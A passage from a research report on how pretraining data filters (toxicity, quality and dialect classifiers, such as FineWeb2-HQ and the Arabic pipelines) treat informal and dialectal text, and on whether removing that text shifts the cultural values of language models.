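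In 13 of 16 languages, translation did better than existing classifiers that had not been trained on similar data. It raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 for Ukrainian and from 0.67 to 0.82 for German. Against classifiers that had been trained on similar data, it did better in only three of seven languages. It also worked less well for languages with less web text and worse translation systems, which are the languages that most need help.

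Four of the 13 wins were in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both methods did worse than guessing. In Tamil, translation raised the AUC from 0.42 to 0.44, which is no use to a developer. Both methods also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew. The five Indian languages all came from one dataset, so a problem with its labels could partly explain the low scores. Translation won in nine of the ten languages with scores above 0.5. The exception was Arabic, where the test consisted of tweets from the Levant.

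One dataset can't establish that translation fails on dialect, but *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) warns that translation can change the meaning of dialectal and code-mixed text, and can add or hide toxicity. Some chatbots also refuse to translate abusive text. The gains in AUC don't show that translation would keep more harmless informal writing, because AUC doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives.

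### Benefits and costs

There are good reasons to filter for toxicity. Web text contains a lot of hate speech and pornography, and models trained on it can produce abuse even in response to harmless prompts. Dan and colleagues point out that filtering works at scale and reduces the number of toxic examples a model learns from. Stranisci and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering made models less likely to generate unsafe text, though it also lowered their benchmark scores somewhat.

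A filter that removes few documents can do only limited damage to a large category of text. Suppose 20% of a corpus is informal and a toxicity filter removes 5% of all documents. Even if every document it removed were informal, the informal share would fall only to 15 / 95, or 15.8%. The hypothetical quality filter from the start of the report, which removed 90% of documents, cut the same share to 8%.

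A filter can remove much of a small group's text even when it removes few documents overall. If a dialect makes up 1% of a corpus, a filter that removes 5% of documents could in principle remove all of it. The C4 list removed 7.6% of documents overall but 42% of those labelled as AAL.

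## Quality filtering in other languages

Until recently, developers applied strict quality classifiers mostly to English. Researchers at EPFL in Switzerland extended the method to 20 languages in 2025 and to more than 100 in 2026, so the same kind of selection now applies to everyday writing in French or Arabic.

### How FineWeb2-HQ selects pages

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built FineWeb2-HQ by filtering FineWeb2 separately in each of 20 languages. For each language, they took these steps:

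1. They collected up to 80,000 positive examples. These were exam questions from MMLU and from INCLUDE, a set of academic and professional exam questions in 44 languages, along with chatbot conversations and instructions with answers from a project called Aya.
2. They drew the same number of random FineWeb2 pages as negative examples.
3. They converted the first 512 tokens of each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content and form. The embeddings came from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that covers 100 languages.
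4. They trained a small neural network to tell the two groups apart by their embeddings.
5. They scored every page and kept the top 10%.

In French, German and Chinese, which are among the biggest languages, 1-billion-parameter models trained on the selected text needed about 20 billion tokens to match the benchmark results that models trained on unfiltered text reached after 119 billion. The unfiltered text had passed FineWeb2's language identification and surface rules, but not a quality classifier.

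Two features of the classifier may help some informal text. Only the opening of a page affects its score, so an edited article would probably score just as well with hundreds of slangy comments below it, if the extraction tool kept them. Some versions of the classifier also tended to keep shorter documents, whereas the English filters in earlier audits scored longer texts higher.

The choice of negative examples looks worse for informal writing. Messmer and colleagues assume only that most random pages are not "well-structured or knowledge-rich". A follow-up from the same group, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, assumes that a random sample of the web is mainly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", which groups friendly forum posts with boilerplate.

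But the assumption doesn't lower any scores by itself, because the random pages include good essays as well as spam. In the formula from Nait Saada and colleagues, *g* / (*g* + *w*), a page's score depends on how common its kind of text is among the positive examples (*g*) compared with the web (*w*). Even a low score can be enough to pass a filter. For one French classifier in the follow-up study, 0.045 was enough to reach the top 10%. Under the formula, a page gets that score when *g* ≈ 0.047 × *w*. If chatty forum posts made up 6% of the French web, they would reach it as long as they made up 0.3% of the positive examples. Real classifiers don't follow the formula exactly, but a small number of informal positive examples could keep a lot of informal text from being filtered out.

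The number of such examples varies enormously by language. The follow-up study drew its positive examples from a larger pool, which contained the following for Spanish, Arabic and Somali:

| Source of positive examples | Spanish | Arabic | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with chatbots | 35,129 | 865 | 0 |
| Exam questions | 14,592 | 14,594 | 0 |
| Instructions and answers written by people for Aya | 3,854 | 4,995 | 7,704 |
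| Questions and instructions based on Wikipedia | 7,012 | 26,214 | 7,036 |
| Other synthetic instructions | 17,428 | 0 | 0 |
| Aya Collection (mostly machine-made) | 3,872,864 | 5,857,458 | 3,582,111 |

A random draw of 100,000 examples would include about 890 conversations in Spanish, 15 in Arabic and none in Somali, so the same recipe produces a different standard of quality in each language. The Somali standard comes almost entirely from the Aya Collection. At least 20 languages, from Galician to Lao, have exactly 3,572,365 examples from this collection, which suggests that most of it is a single set of machine-translated texts. If so, the classifier's examples of good Somali are largely translated text, which may differ from the Somali used in both newspapers and group chats.

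### Harder negatives and translated scores

The follow-up study also tested a stricter kind of negative example. It replaced random pages with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which are mostly well written but not very informative. One example is a French primary school's news page about enrolment numbers and a newspaper collection. The study describes the page as "flawlessly written" but treats it as one the classifier should reject, because its content is local and soon out of date.

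Training on pages the classifier selected raised average benchmark scores in French and Spanish. But the classifier could also remove everyday writing because of its subject, even if it ignored style, since people write to friends and neighbours about local, short-lived things.

The study's examples of French pages with the largest ranking changes show the same pattern. A classifier trained on five other Romance languages ranked a psalm 332 million places higher than a classifier trained on French did, and a report on a 200-metre race 304 million places lower. The study interprets this as a sign that transfer between languages favours encyclopedic text over everyday reporting. These are extreme cases chosen for discussion, so they don't show how common such shifts are.

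In October 2026, the group published *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, which presents a method that needs no positive examples in other languages. A language model translated about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English, and the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM scored the translations. The researchers then trained a small network to predict each score from the embedding of the original page, so the finished classifier can score an Arabic page without translating it.

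This method might treat dialect more fairly than the older one. English has no counterpart to the gap between Egyptian and Standard Arabic, so *ʿāwiz ēh* and *mādhā turīd* both become "What do you want?" and should get similar scores. But the translator was instructed to preserve style and even typos, so a chatty page should stay chatty in English. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier tends to score chatty English below the same facts written in the style of Wikipedia. The new classifier may therefore penalise an informal tone more than dialect itself, though this is a prediction based on the design and not a measured result.

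The researchers tested the classifier on encyclopedia-style articles they generated in eight languages, including Arabic, Kazakh and Basque. It scored these articles above ordinary web pages, even in languages missing from its training data. This is a sensible test for a filter meant to find educational text, but a classifier that simply rewarded formal style would also pass, so the test can't settle whether this one does.

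### The top tenth of each language

In all three EPFL studies, the researchers rank pages only against others in the same language, which protects languages in which every page scores low. The October study found lower scores in languages missing from its classifier's training data, so a single cutoff for all languages would have removed more of their text.

Ranking within each language preserves the balance between languages, but it doesn't protect informal text, and a stricter cutoff magnifies even a mild bias. Suppose 20% of the pages in a language are informal. Scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread, but the average informal page scores half a standard deviation lower than the average page of other kinds. The result then depends on how much the developer keeps:

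| Pages kept overall | Informal pages kept | Other pages kept | Informal share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 40% | 60% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 22.4% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 11.4% | 8.8% |

In every row, the filter favors other pages over informal ones. It is 1.5 times as likely to keep them at the loosest setting and 2.6 times as likely at the strictest. A developer who cares about informal text therefore has reason to ask whether 10% is the best rate.

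The benchmark evidence for keeping 10% is mixed. Messmer and colleagues compared 10%, 15% and 20% in Chinese, German and French, and 10% did best with their preferred classifier. With the follow-up study's multilingual classifier, keeping 15% instead of 10% raised the average score from 40.6% to 42.1% in French and from 38.6% to 39.0% in Spanish, but lowered it from 42.4% to 42.1% in Chinese. Drawing a different random sample of training examples for the classifier shifted the French average by 0.8 points, and only the French gain from keeping 15% is clearly larger than that.

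### Keeping 56% of Arabic

Arabic is the most useful test case outside English because its everyday and formal varieties differ so much and several teams have published their filters for it. It makes up only about 0.5% of web text.

In their experiments at EPFL, Messmer and colleagues kept 56% of Arabic pages because keeping 10% would have left too little text for training runs of the length they wanted. At this looser setting, their filtered model beat the unfiltered one on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the simple average of the published scores rose from 42.8% to 43.5%. But the Arabic part of the dataset they released contains only the top 10%, about 5.6 million documents.

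*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* compared the rates using 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 103 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on 13 Arabic benchmarks.

| Arabic pages kept | Classifier trained on Arabic only | Multilingual classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 37.1% | 37.6% |
| 20% | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 36.6% | 37.0% |

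The model trained without any quality classifier scored 37.1%. Keeping 56% beat keeping 10% or 20% with either classifier, but only one of the six filtered models clearly beat no filtering. Its lead of about 0.5 points is not much larger than the 0.3-point shift from changing the classifier's random sample.

Repetition is also a serious confound in the comparison. To reach the same amount of training text, the researchers repeated the 20% selection five times and the 10% selection ten times, while the 56% models trained on each token at most twice. The lower scores may come from the repetition, the loss of useful pages, or both. The distinction matters less to a developer than to a researcher, because anyone who discards 90% of a scarce language has to repeat the rest, find more text elsewhere or train on less of that language.

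Much informal Arabic may have been missing from these experiments. GlotLID, the language identifier FineWeb2 uses, has separate labels for Egyptian, Moroccan and other varieties, so it had probably sorted many dialectal pages out of the main Arabic section before any quality classifier ran. The follow-up study's pool contains about 3.6 million positive examples labelled Egyptian Arabic, but only 529 of these come from the part of Aya that people wrote by hand. Nearly all the rest are in the block that is probably machine-translated.

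### Three Arabic pipelines

The EPFL researchers applied one method to many languages. Teams building models mainly for Arabic have made more specific choices, some of which directly affect dialect.

Fanar is a family of Arabic and English models from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. In *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out that Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in media and education, is nobody's native language. Yet one of their filters uses it as the norm, removing the 5% of each dataset with the highest perplexity under a small Modern Standard Arabic model trained on Wikipedia.

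Dialect would raise a page's perplexity, as slang does in English. Whether a page in dialect ends up in the worst 5% depends on the rest of the dataset. If the dataset contains a lot of garbled text with even higher perplexity, that text could fill the 5%, and the dialect pages would be kept. In a clean dataset, dialect pages would be among the first removed.

Fanar also has an educational classifier, built with almost the same rating instructions as FineWeb-Edu's. A language model rated a million Arabic web pages from 0 to 5, and Abbas and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on those ratings. They removed pages that scored 0 or 1, about 20% of the data. FineWeb-Edu's cutoff of 3 is far stricter. They found that the low-scoring pages included advertisements and adult content that earlier filters had missed.

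The timing made this filter even milder. The team trained Fanar Star, their from-scratch model, on the full corpus twice before applying the educational filter for the later passes. Low-scoring pages therefore made up a smaller share of the model's training but were still part of it. Removal rates alone don't reflect this difference, which could matter if a model needs only a modest amount of informal text to learn from.

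Fanar's choice of sources may affect how much informal text its training data contains more than either filter does. The English data includes 53.4 billion tokens of social media, about 10% of the English total, which the team added from Reddit to capture conversational language. The Arabic data has no social media category. It consists of web pages, which include some dialect, news, books, encyclopedic text, machine translations (49.3 billion tokens, or 12% of the Arabic) and a small remainder. Loosening the filters would not correct this imbalance, because it comes from the choice of sources.

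In the Saudi project behind *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, informal Arabic can be lost before any quality filter runs, including the educational classifier the team tried. The team kept a page only if a language identifier identified its main language as Arabic. For older crawls, it first searched for common Arabic letters, which ruled out any page written entirely in romanised Arabic.

The team also measured how much the basic filters helped. It trained models with 1.23 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from four stages of the pipeline and tested them on ten Arabic benchmarks:

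| Stage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw Arabic pages | 33.61% |
| About half of the rule-based filters | 34.00% |
| All of the rule-based filters | 33.65% |
| All rules plus deduplication | 34.03% |

The full set of rules improved the average over raw text by a negligible 0.04 points, and deduplication added another 0.38. The models were small and the training runs short, so the rules may help in larger ones. But the experiment gives little reason to think that a page must pass every rule to be useful for training.

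*AQL-Lite* (Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane, 2026) is the only one of the three projects designed to exclude dialect altogether. The researchers wanted to adapt an existing multilingual model to Modern Standard Arabic. They trained a classifier on 70,000 hand-labelled samples to tell the standard variety from dialect, and kept only the documents it classified as standard.

| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
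| Raw crawl | 885 billion |
| After cleaning and surface rules | 325 billion |
| After the dialect classifier | 275 billion |
| After quality and safety scoring and deduplication | 215 billion |

The dialect classifier removed 50 billion tokens, or 15.4% of the text that reached it. That figure doesn't measure how much Arabic web text is dialect, because the classifier presumably misjudged some standard Arabic, and the surface rules had already removed some dialect. One of those rules requires at least 70% of a document's characters to be Arabic, and Boukhalfa and colleagues acknowledge that it discards code-switched text. Another requires between 15% and 45% of the words to be on a list of common function words. If the list contains only standard forms, Egyptian pages would be less likely to pass, because many of the most common Egyptian words would not count.

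After further training on 1 billion tokens of curated text, the model averaged 3.51 points higher on four Arabic benchmarks than after training on the same amount of raw web text. But the curated text had gone through every stage of the pipeline, not just dialect removal, so the gain doesn't show that removing dialect helped. The base model had also already learned from a broad multilingual corpus, which may have included plenty of dialect.

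### Evidence from regional benchmarks

If these classifiers removed what is distinctive about a region, models trained on the filtered text should know less about that region. The October 2026 EPFL study, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, offers the best evidence that they don't. It tested models on INCLUDE, which has many questions about regional knowledge, such as local law and history. Both adapted English classifiers raised scores at every model size:

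| Model size | No quality classifier | Adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier | Adapted DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 28.2% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 30.1% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 38.0% | 38.2% | 38.6% |

The gains on INCLUDE from the adapted classifiers are small but hard to dismiss as circular, because those classifiers learned only from English scores for translated web pages. FineWeb2-HQ's classifier learned from INCLUDE questions, so it's unsurprising if it selects text that helps with them. If a quality standard developed for English had badly damaged regional knowledge, the INCLUDE scores should have fallen with the adapted classifiers.

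The study also used CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about the cultures of different countries. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.616 when its training data was filtered with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier, and 0.614 with the strongest multilingual baseline, an expanded version of FineWeb2-HQ's classifier. The researchers concluded that adapting an English classifier does not introduce cultural bias of its own.

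For CulturalBench, however, the study reports no model trained on unfiltered data. It compares one filter with another, so both could have lowered the score by the same amount. The model scored 0.576 before the final training stage, which used the filtered text. Its score rose after that stage, but the rise can't be credited to filtering, because extra training on unfiltered text also raises scores. On the study's other benchmarks, the same extra training without a quality classifier raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 52.4% to 52.9%.

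The final stage was also short. The 8-billion-parameter model had already learned from 9.5 trillion tokens, and the filtered text added 63 billion, less than 1% of the total. Any cultural effect of filtering, good or bad, would probably be larger if a developer filtered the whole corpus. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the selected text, which makes those models more informative about this effect, but they tested only the largest model on CulturalBench.

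The results for single countries are based on few questions. For France, the expanded FineWeb2-HQ classifier led to a score of 64% and the adapted one to 57%, which would match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 14. The overall averages are more stable, but a gap of 0.002 is too small to count as a difference.

The INCLUDE gains don't extend reliably to Arabic. The April 2026 follow-up, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, reports results by language. In French, its multilingual classifier raised the INCLUDE score from 38.7% to 42.2%, or to 47.3% when it kept 15% of pages. In Arabic, eight of the nine models trained on filtered text did worse than the model trained on unfiltered text, and the ninth was ahead by one question out of 552. The weakest was 19 questions behind. Gaps this small can arise by chance, so they don't prove that filtering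 harms regional knowledge in Arabic. Still, the results show that an average across many languages can hide one where filtering doesn't help.

The October study's conclusion about bias also depends on the assumption that "the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased". The FineWeb-Edu classifier's preference for Wikipedia's style is evidence against that assumption. The study found that the new classifier reproduces the English scores quite well, which makes it more likely to reproduce that preference in other languages.

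Both benchmarks also use written questions to test knowledge rather than values. A model could learn French inheritance law or the date of a Japanese festival entirely from formal prose. Higher scores are therefore good evidence that filtering doesn't remove regional facts, at least in the languages where scores rose, but scores could rise even if filtering removed nearly all informal text.

### What a direct measurement would need

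The EPFL studies evaluate classifiers mainly by benchmark scores and don't report what share of informal or dialectal pages each classifier kept in any language. Among the Arabic pipelines, AQL-Lite comes closest to reporting this, but its figure of 84.6% is the share of all tokens that passed a classifier built to remove dialect. That figure doesn't show how a general quality classifier treats dialect, or how any of these filters treats casual writing in the standard variety.

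The missing measurement would take few resources. Messmer and colleagues have published the embeddings of FineWeb2 pages in 20 languages, and the October study released its classifiers. Speakers of Arabic could label a few thousand pages by variety and formality, match them by topic and length, and count how many of each kind reach the top 10%. They would also have to include pages that FineWeb2 files under Egyptian or another dialect, because the main Arabic section leaves out much of the writing the test is about.

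## What model values are, and whether informal text carries different norms

A model can do well on tests of regional knowledge, such as INCLUDE and CulturalBench, and still give advice that people in the region would find strange, so its values need separate tests.

### Fluency, knowledge, norms and values

Four things are easy to confuse, and the invented questions below test each of them for Chinese. All the questions are about caring for ageing parents.

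| What the question tests | Test question |
|---|---|
| Fluency | How would I tell a friend, in everyday Chinese, that my mother is moving in with us? |
| Knowledge of the culture | What does China's 2013 law on the rights of older people encourage adult children to do? |
| Recognition of norms | A son in a Chinese village moves his widowed mother into a care home. How would most of his neighbours judge him? |
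| The model's own values | My mother wants to live with me, but I'd have to give up my job to look after her. What should I do? |

A researcher can check the first answer by asking native speakers, the second by reading the law (which encourages frequent visits home), and the third by asking villagers. The last question has no correct answer, so the model's recommendation and the considerations it puts first are evidence of its values. If the model can act for its user, actions such as booking a care home before anyone has asked the mother are also evidence.

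*The Culture Within* (2026) reports that models represent two countries as more alike when their people gave similar answers to a values survey, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.54 across 43 countries. This is knowledge about other people's values, which a model can have without holding those values itself, just as a sociologist can know which countries are the most religious without being religious.

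A model can also recognise a norm without applying it. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads a conversation, is given the country and region, and picks the most culturally appropriate next line. A correct choice doesn't show how the model would respond if it weren't told the place or asked for an appropriate reply.

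In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when people ask for advice or opinions in Arabic. They gave six models 1,623 prompts on subjects such as family, modesty and religion. Three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explained every rating.

Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a newer version of the Qatari model, averaged 3.83, but they lost points for different reasons. Of the explanations for Gemini's low ratings, 28% cited a secular or Western framing and 6% cited a factual or scriptural error. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%.

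The team then added an instruction to answer in line with Arabic values. This raised Gemini's score from 3.92 to 4.57, as measured by an automatic scorer trained on the human ratings. Gemini had evidently learned many of the norms but didn't follow them by default.

These scores measure how well an answer fits what the raters expect, and the raters sometimes disagreed completely. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5, often because one rater wanted a clear Arab-Islamic position and another wanted a balanced account. Most of the prompts came from logs in which users had reported an answer as inappropriate, so the subjects were also unusually contentious.

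### Comparing a model with a population

Researchers usually measure a model's values with questions from surveys of people, most often the World Values Survey. Its latest completed round covered 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). People also express values in conversation and everyday decisions, but *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) points out that no other source covers as many countries with the same questions.

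A typical comparison has three steps:

1. Researchers give the model a survey question with the answer options that people had.
2. They ask it many times, or read off the probability it assigns to each option, to get a distribution of answers.
3. They measure how far this distribution is from the answers in each country.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a study of this kind with four models, 101 questions and 13 language-country pairs, including Arabic paired with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

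One simple measure of distance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of percentages:

distance = ½ × Σ |model's share − population's share|

Suppose the statement is "Adult children have a duty to care for their parents", and the answers are as follows:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 45% | 35% | 20% | – |
| Country A | 70% | 15% | 15% | 25 points |
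| Country B | 40% | 25% | 35% | 15 points |

For Country A, the differences are 25, 20 and 5 points, and half their sum is 25. The model is closer to Country B on this question. A second model that agreed every time would be 30 points from Country A, farther than the first model, even though it always gives the answer most people in Country A chose. The measure therefore depends on how varied a model's answers are as well as on which answer it favours.

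Other studies place models on a map of cultures. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) explains that the map condenses the average answers to ten questions into two scales, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Because a country's position is an average, two countries can share a position even if people in one of them disagree with each other far more.

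*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) summarises earlier studies of this kind, in which models' answers tended to resemble those of people in the United States or other Western countries, sometimes even when the question was in another language. Exceptions include a questionnaire on which GPT-4's answers fitted Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

### Wording and language

According to the same summary, small changes to a prompt can change a model's choice, and a forced choice can differ from the model's free-form answer. A model might agree that children have a duty to care for their parents, then advise the user with the ailing mother to look for a good care home.

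Instructions that seem neutral can affect a model's answers as much as the question does. When Altinisik and colleagues told models to answer clearly and objectively, the score of Allam-7B, an Arabic-focused model, fell from 3.47 to 2.79, while Gemini's barely changed. They suspect the instruction encouraged the "both sides" answers that raters disliked.

The language of the prompt also affects the result. Gemini scored 3.92 in Arabic, 3.26 when the team translated the prompts into English, and 3.07 in Chinese. Five of the six models scored lower in English than in Arabic. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models answering a questionnaire about moral concerns gave sanctity unusual weight in Hindi.

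Such shifts have several possible causes. A translated word for "duty" may be stronger or weaker than the original. The model may have learned different norms from text in each language. Its answers may also depend on who the user is likely to be, since a question in English is weaker evidence that the user wants advice based on Arab norms. A comparison of two models has to use the same wording and language for both, or these effects could look like a difference in values.

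To find out whether informal text carries different norms, researchers have to compare formal and informal texts directly, because surveys compare countries rather than ways of writing. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) also notes that the World Values Survey captures only a country's mainstream views.

### A family dispute in Cairo

Suppose a man in Cairo wants to sell the flat that he and his sister inherited, although their widowed mother still lives there. His sister asks for advice on an Egyptian Arabic forum. People reply that he should be ashamed of himself, that an uncle should talk to him, and that going to court would disgrace the family. A newspaper article in Standard Arabic about a similar dispute quotes a lawyer on the heirs' rights and advises families to put their agreements in writing.

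A model that learned about such disputes only from newspapers might advise the sister to see a lawyer, while one also trained on the forum might suggest going to the uncle first. The two sources may well contain similar advice on other points, such as not forcing the mother out.

The forum and the newspaper in the example also differ in purpose as well as register, because the forum answers a personal question and the newspaper explains the law. An advice column in Standard Arabic might recommend the uncle too. A fair comparison needs formal and informal texts on the same question.

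There are good reasons to expect informal text to carry somewhat different norms from formal text. Editors decide what a newspaper prints, and journalists quote officials and experts more often than they quote ordinary people. People may also admit things under a pseudonym that they wouldn't put in a signed article.

Dialect may also carry more local norms than Standard Arabic. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) argues that treating Arab culture as uniform hides regional differences. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) presents a test of Saudi dialect and describes knowledge that people learn more from experience than from formal teaching, including proverbs, telephone etiquette and indirect ways of settling conflicts. A corpus without dialect could lack some of these norms, unless people also describe them in Standard Arabic.

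### Evidence from German, Chinese and Italian

Toepfl and Piwoni (2015), in *Public Spheres in Interaction*, compared German news articles with the reader comments below them, so language and subject were the same in both. The subject was the Alternative for Germany (AfD), then a new party opposed to the euro, which had just won 4.7% of the vote in the 2013 election. The 22 articles, from nine news sites, almost uniformly dismissed the party. Of the 3,154 comments, 74% disputed the coverage, accused the media or political establishment of unfairness to the party, or expressed support for it in some other way.

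Some extraction tools keep articles and drop comments, which would remove most of the support for the AfD from this small collection. A toxicity filter might have kept most of the supportive comments, since Toepfl and Piwoni considered only about one in eight impolite in tone. But the study covers opinions of one party in a single week, which are a poor guide to more lasting norms about family or honesty.

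*Contesting Filial Piety* (Zhang, 2025) comes closer to examining such norms by comparing Chinese policy documents and official media with discussions on the websites Zhihu and Douban. The official texts assume that children owe their parents care. One government plan lists the tradition of filial piety among the country's resources for coping with an ageing population.

Some people online agreed, but much of the discussion was about whether the duty still made sense. One commenter told readers to forget about having children as security for old age, because a child might turn out to be a "useless son" who drains their money. Another thought most people would still need their children's help, but described it as sharing warmth rather than repayment for raising them.

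Both comments come from a thread called "What is it like to get married without children?", which probably attracted people with doubts. Zhang's working paper is qualitative and doesn't report what share of comments rejected the duty. The official texts also have a political purpose, so the contrast may be between the state and its citizens more than between formal and informal Chinese.

In Zhang's material, the informal writing was often less traditional than the formal writing, but in the Cairo example it was more traditional. If both patterns occur, removing informal text would not push models towards the same values in every language.

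*Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge the same moral question differently in the language they use at home. Its 298 participants spoke both Italian and Venetian, a regional language used mostly with family and friends. About half heard recorded moral dilemmas in Italian, and the rest heard them in Venetian.

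Each dilemma had two versions. In one, a police officer could torture a suspect to find bombs that might injure many people. In the other, the bombs would only spray paint. Someone who follows a rule against torture rejects it in both cases, while someone who weighs the consequences may accept it in the first. The researchers calculated two scores from how often each person rejected harm:

*U* = rejection rate when the benefit is small − rejection rate when it is large

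*D* = rejection rate when the benefit is large / (1 − *U*)

*U* measures how much a person weighs consequences, and *D* measures how much they follow rules. Someone who rejects harm in 84% of the small-benefit cases and 51% of the large-benefit cases has a *U* of 0.84 − 0.51 = 0.33 and a *D* of 0.51 / (1 − 0.33) = 0.76.

The average *D* was 0.766 in Italian and 0.701 in Venetian. Neither *U* nor the share of large-benefit cases in which people accepted harm differed significantly. The effect may be even smaller among people who write in Venetian, because *D* rose with proficiency in the language. A second group of Italians showed a similar drop in *D* in English. Peressotti and colleagues suggest that people learn common moral rules from sources such as schools and the media, which rarely use Venetian or English. Their experiment tested how people respond to a question, so it doesn't show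 that people would express different norms in writing.

### Objections to the premise

One objection is that people who write online don't represent their community. In the German study, about three quarters of comments sided with a party that fewer than one in twenty voters had chosen. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) cites research in which the values found in tweets from different places did not correlate with survey results. That research used word lists to identify values, which may partly explain the lack of correlation.

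This objection counts against the claim that informal text shows what a community really thinks. But the second premise requires only that informal and formal texts express different norms, which the objection doesn't refute. A model learns from the comments whether or not their writers are typical. If the writers aren't typical, though, removing their text could bring the model closer to the population's views.

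Formal writing also contains local norms. A story on a Chinese state platform that praises a 50-year-old villager for looking after her mother-in-law would teach a model a good deal about family duty. Newspapers in the same language can also reflect different norms. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) presents a dataset in which the preferred answers about alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. A filter that kept only Standard Arabic could still retain texts from all three countries.

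Some text that appears to be dialect is imitation, such as the marketing copy in African American Language that annotators found in C4, and it may reflect an advertiser's norms.

These objections make it risky to assume that any informal text carries different norms. The German and Chinese studies support the premise for particular subjects, but neither covered dialect or measured how the norms in a whole corpus would change without its informal text.

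### The Culture Funnel

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) measured how much training data has cultural content. They used a language model, Command A, to tag each of 5.6 million samples from ten datasets as involving cultural knowledge, preferences, social interaction, stereotypes or general cultural references, or as having no cultural content.

These tags identify cultural content, not values. The tagging instructions count an arithmetic problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees as cultural. The largest groups of cultural samples were knowledge and general references, which may not include any judgement about how people should behave.

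People often disagreed about the tags. Three annotators checked 100 prompts in each of six languages, with Chinese in both scripts. Their agreement on culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the model and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. The tags are therefore better for detecting large differences between datasets than small ones.

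The cultural share varied widely by subject, both in web text for pretraining (from a corpus called CulturaX) and in instructions for post-training (from a dataset called Dolci):

| Subject | Web text | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88% | 49% |
| Social sciences | 87% | 39% |
| General | 74% | 28% |
| Conversation | 61% | 6% |
| Mathematics | 18% | 3% |
| Science | 15% | 1% |
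| All subjects | 65% | 12% |

"General" covers text that doesn't fit another category, including recipes, lifestyle blogs and social media. The 61% for conversation is based on only 668 of about 860,000 web documents.

In the web figures, the share of cultural content is highest in the humanities and social sciences, which include a lot of formal writing. This gives little support to the idea that cultural content is mainly found in informal text. An educational filter that favours history could raise the cultural share of a corpus while removing most of its forum posts. Sahu and colleagues didn't tag formality, and CulturaX had already been filtered, so their data can't show whether this happens.

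The overall share fell from 65% in the web text to 12% in the instructions and 0.8% in OpenThoughts, a dataset for training models to reason. The paper describes a consistent decline, but the share was 18% in a dataset of preferences between answers, which developers typically use after instruction data.

The cultural share falls from 65% in the web sample to 12% in the instructions, and much of that fall comes from a different mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the instructions but less than 0.1% of the web sample. If each subject had kept its cultural share from the web sample, the overall share in the instructions would still have been only about 35%, so the change in subjects accounts for about 30 of the 53 percentage points. Part of the rest may come from the method, because Sahu and colleagues tagged full web pages but only the prompts in the instruction data.

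## Whether filtering changes a model's values

The most direct test would be to filter the same text in two ways, train a model on each version, give both models the same post-training, and compare their answers to questions about how people should behave. No published study appears to have done this for informal text in a language other than English. Several studies have run part of the test, mostly in English, and others have changed the training text in ways that resemble filtering.

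### Training runs that change only the filter

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 English models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the training text at a time. Some runs varied a quality classifier that scores text by its similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, and others varied a toxicity filter based on Perspective scores. The researchers then measured how often the models produced toxic text when given prompts about gender, race, religion and other topics.

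The models trained on data with the heaviest toxicity filtering produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic text. The strictest filter setting removed 39% of C4 and lowered question answering scores by 2.7% on average.

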